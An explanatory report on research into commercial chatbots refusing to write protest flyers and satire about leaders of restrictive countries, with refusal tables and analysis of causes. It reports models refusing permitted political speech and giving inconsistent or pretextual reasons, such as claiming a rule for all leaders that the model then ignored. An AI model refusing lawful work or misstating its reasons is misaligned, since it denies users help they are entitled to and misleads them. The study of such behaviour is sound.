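The best evidence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, and the researchers tested one of Meta's models, but Meta had no role in the study.

In March 2026 the researchers tested ten commercial models, eight from American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and two from China's DeepSeek. Two of the seven requests were for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

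For each of ten places, the researchers made every request about a named leader, a high office, a ruling institution and the government as a whole. They repeated everything five times and had 13,524 responses after losing some to technical failures.

Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey counted as restrictive because they have laws against criticising the authorities and actively enforce them. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States counted as permissive because they have no such laws or rarely enforce them. Freedom House rates the first five "not free" and the others "free". The Oversight Board regards laws of this kind as incompatible with Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

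The researchers sent the requests in English from an Australian internet address to models hosted mainly in the United States. They turned off the hosting companies' optional content filters and told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. People who use the companies' own apps may get different results.

On average, the models refused 14 per cent of the requests for flyers and limericks about permissive places and 34 per cent of those about restrictive ones. Calvert (2026) points out in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the figure for China was 45 per cent. DeepSeek's two models do not account for the gap, since the averages without them would be roughly 16 and 34 per cent.

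The averages conceal very different models. This table gives the refusal rates for flyers and limericks for eight of the ten.

| Model | Developer | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
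| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

The other two, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, refused many requests even about permissive places. These figures are from spring 2026, and all the companies have since released newer models.

Each percentage in the table is based on about 200 responses, which came from only 40 different requests, each repeated five times. Each group has five countries, so one unusual country can also change the result a good deal. According to the study's statistical analysis, the overall gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. By the study's estimate, a restrictive country raises the odds of a refusal by a factor of between about 3 and 27.

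### Five flyers for each leader

The clearest contrasts are between named leaders. The next table covers three of the American models and shows how many of five identical requests for a protest flyer each one refused.

| Target of the flyer | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
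| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five flyers about King Sihamoni of Cambodia. With so few attempts, the difference between three refusals and five means little. But Claude Sonnet 4 refused five of its ten requests about Xi and Trump, and all five were about Xi. If the refusals had fallen at random among the ten requests, this would happen about once in 250 times.

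Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern, because it is a democracy where people can freely criticise the president, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with an average of 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive places. Local law and danger to the user don't easily explain this. The model may have learned to treat anything close to Chinese politics as sensitive.

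Refusals also varied with the kind of request. Most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, much as the Chinese models refused requests to organise more often than requests to write alone. For opinions, the gap between permissive and restrictive places disappeared, with the models refusing 41 per cent of requests for each. They refused 94 per cent of requests about violence for permissive places and 92 per cent for restrictive ones.

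### The reasons the models gave

Some refusals contained a version of the public-order rationale that governments use to justify restricting political speech. When asked for a flyer against the Chinese government, Claude Opus 4 answered that such material could be inflammatory, escalate tension or put people at risk. DeepSeek-R1 warned that a flyer about China could incite discord.

Other refusals cited foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer about the Thai king on the ground that it could not violate lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch. But it wrote all five flyers about Erdoğan, although insulting the president is also a crime in Turkey. Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five as well, but refused one about Xi, partly on the ground that criticising leaders could be illegal in China. If these models were applying foreign insult laws, they did so selectively.

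A third kind of answer cited a general policy. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to produce a flyer about Erdoğan, saying it could not target specific world leaders and adding, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." It then produced every flyer requested about Trump and King Charles, so the refusal did not come from a rule the model applied to everyone.

The contradiction is weaker evidence of a pretext than it would be if a minister had given that explanation, because ministers usually know why they acted and can choose to hide it. A language model produces its explanation in the same way as the rest of its answer, by generating text that fits the request, and has no record of its training to consult. Once it has begun a refusal, it may give the sort of reason that usually follows one, whether or not that reason had any effect. The Oversight Board therefore treats these explanations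 only as clues to the data and training behind the answers, and warns that their confident tone may mislead users.

Gemini 3 Pro mentioned criminal penalties and lèse-majesté in almost all its refusals about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs, so it had clearly learned to connect the monarchs with these laws. But it could have learned this from a rule written at Google or from thousands of news reports about people jailed for insulting the Thai king.

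### Deliberate restriction

A company might restrict criticism of a foreign government because it wants to sell its services in that country, or because officials have privately asked it to, which would leave no public trace. All six developers tell their users not to break local laws, so it wouldn't be surprising if one had trained a model to be careful about those laws.

The results don't fit a company-wide policy of this kind very well. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 per cent of the requests about restrictive countries, while its Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every flyer about Xi, but only one of its 31 clear yes-or-no answers about China's leaders and institutions was favourable. A company trying to please Beijing would be unlikely to allow unfavourable answers about the government while blocking the flyers. The results for DeepSeek's models are more consistent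 with deliberate protection. All 60 clear opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave about China were favourable.

### Over-broad safety training

Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests by training them on examples of such requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how a model trained this way can learn to refuse in response to harmless wording that happens to appear in the examples, as well as to the danger itself. If many of the examples mention unrest in authoritarian countries, the model might also refuse a request for a peaceful flyer for Bangkok.

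This would explain why the refusals are so erratic, and perhaps also the results for Taiwan. But the models can't simply be reacting to the words "protest" and "China", because one of the opinion questions contained both, and the opinion questions as a group showed no gap. The trigger would have to be the place combined with a request to produce material. Nobody has tested this on the models in the study, and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still understand little about why models trained on correctly labelled examples refuse harmless requests.

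### Concern for users at risk

Concern for users might explain some of these refusals, and also the American models' refusals about China in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Insulting the monarchy in Thailand is punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and a thoughtful friend might also hesitate to help someone do it.

The models' opinions give some support to this explanation. Among responses that advised against protesting, 133 of 232 (57 per cent) mentioned risk when the country was restrictive, compared with 18 of 145 (12 per cent) when the place was permissive. These counts include the models' written reasoning, which is no more reliable than their answers as an account of what caused the advice. DeepSeek and Llama models accounted for most of the difference between the two groups.

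The Oversight Board objects that the user was in Australia, where criticising the Thai king is legal. It warns that people planning a demonstration in Brisbane against events in China or Saudi Arabia might get less help from these models. But when the researchers asked for a flyer, they said that the protest was in the country concerned and did not tell the model where the user was. A model could reasonably have assumed that the flyer was for use in Beijing or Riyadh.

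Researchers could largely settle whether concern for the user explains these refusals by requesting two flyers against Xi Jinping that differ only in the location of the protest, Beijing or Brisbane. If a model refused only the Beijing flyer, concern for the user would be a plausible cause. If it refused both, the Brisbane warning would be right, and concern for the user would explain much less.

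Even sincere concern for users doesn't make refusal necessary. The model could write the flyer and add a clear warning about the local law. People who risk prison for their politics usually know more about the danger than they would learn from a chatbot, and they may reasonably prefer to decide for themselves.

### State-coordinated media in training data

Governments can also influence a model without contacting its developer, because they produce some of the text it learns from. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) traces this influence in six linked studies, focusing mainly on China.

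Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for documents that shared long runs of words with about 531,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the total, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

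Companies don't publish the training data for their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the state material. They took 20-word phrases typical of it and gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the dataset.

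The researchers then tested cause and effect by further training an older Meta model, Llama 2 13B, on different kinds of Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. The original model called China an autocracy, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy. In their Good Authority summary, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers advise caution about this experiment because recently added text influences a model more.

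To look for the same effect in commercial models, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 identical questions in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. On other subjects, they chose the Chinese one about half the time, as expected from guessing. A wider test covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government in the local language compared with English. Good Authority reports that the findings held when the researchers repeated the tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5.

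This is strong evidence that state media affects what American models say in Chinese, but much weaker evidence that it explains the refused flyers. Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were, not how often the models refused, and the Llama experiment had its strongest effects in Chinese and in languages with similar scripts. The flyer requests were all in English, where state media is a small part of the data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counts public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media along with government mouthpieces, and still finds that state media supplied only about 0.2 per cent of English web pages in 2025. However, the share of those pages from outlets under government control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent outlets blocked the programs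 that collect web pages for AI training.

Developers can filter out propaganda, but doing so involves a political judgment. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes special filtering of Russian-language data, partly because Russian law suppresses alternative views on some subjects. Preventing misinformation is a reasonable justification here, but it is still fair to ask whether the developer filters other governments' propaganda as strictly.

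### What an unequal result is worth

These causes can act together, and the study can't separate them because it examined only the models' answers. The Oversight Board suggests that weak associations from training data may explain some of the differences, while later training more likely explains the consistent ones. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor writes that poor checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

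This uncertainty affects the even-enforcement test. In the earlier worked example, a reader who began with a 1 in 4 chance of a pretext became 67 per cent confident of one after seeing a large gap. That calculation assumed that a restriction with no hidden motive would produce such a gap only 10 per cent of the time. But at least three of the eight American models showed a gap of 29 points or more. If nobody ordered any of those gaps, that figure is nearer 38 per cent for language models, and the same reader should be only about 35 per cent confident.

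Eight models are too few to estimate that rate precisely, and 10 per cent may still be right for officials who choose posts individually. But a chatbot's unequal refusals are weak evidence of motive without further evidence, such as a known rule, a change after an official complaint, or a pattern that protects the government with power over the company.

American regulators could make the same mistake. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert points out that all but one of its examples were hypothetical. An investigator who found Claude Sonnet 4's flyer results could easily mistake them for proof of a hidden agenda.

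### The companies' response

The developers have said almost nothing publicly about either study. The Associated Press emailed several of them about the flyer results and received no immediate reply (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google didn't respond (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*).

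European judges may draw conclusions when a government withholds information that only it has. A company's failure to answer a reporter's email is much weaker evidence, since the company may have many reasons for not replying, including that it doesn't yet know why its model behaves as it does.

### Would disclosure reveal a pretext?

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish and explain their responses to government requests that affect a model's answers, from training to everyday use. It also wants them to say in advance how they will handle demands that conflict with human rights law. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the Board has no formal way to make the companies it tested do any of this.

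Published government requests would be most useful if they included the date, the wording and the models affected. Researchers could then compare a model's refusals before and after a request. If Gemini had begun refusing to write flyers about the Thai king a month after a letter from the Thai government, the letter would be a much better explanation than an accident of training. Researchers could also compare the government's stated reason with what it asked the company to block. They would learn far less from an annual count of requests by country.

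An empty list wouldn't prove that a refusal was accidental. Governments can forbid companies to discuss their orders, as X told users in India, and a company may act on a minister's complaint without receiving a request. Yandex's fear of being banned would not have appeared in a list of formal demands. The proposal does cover informal pressure, but companies would have to decide what counts as pressure and then admit yielding to it.

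The other main remedy is to tell users when a legal restriction, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. This works well for deleted posts. Meta already tells people when it has removed something because of a government request, which it can do because an employee or software recorded the reason. An AI company could do the same for an output filter, since the filter can record which rule it applied.

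When a refusal comes from training, there may be no record of its cause. Gemini 3 Pro's answer about lèse-majesté looks like the notice the Oversight Board wants, because it names a country and a law, but nobody outside Google knows whether that law influenced the refusal. If companies let their models write the notices, users will get more explanations like this one. A reliable notice has to come from a record kept outside the model, and when the company doesn't know the cause, it should say so in the notice.

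Companies could do more to identify unintended refusals by searching the examples and instructions they use in fine-tuning. If these train the model to refuse criticism of foreign monarchs, someone made that decision and can be asked why. Otherwise, the model probably overgeneralised from other training, and the company can add examples of lawful protest flyers and test it again. An independent auditor could run the same search without publishing the data.
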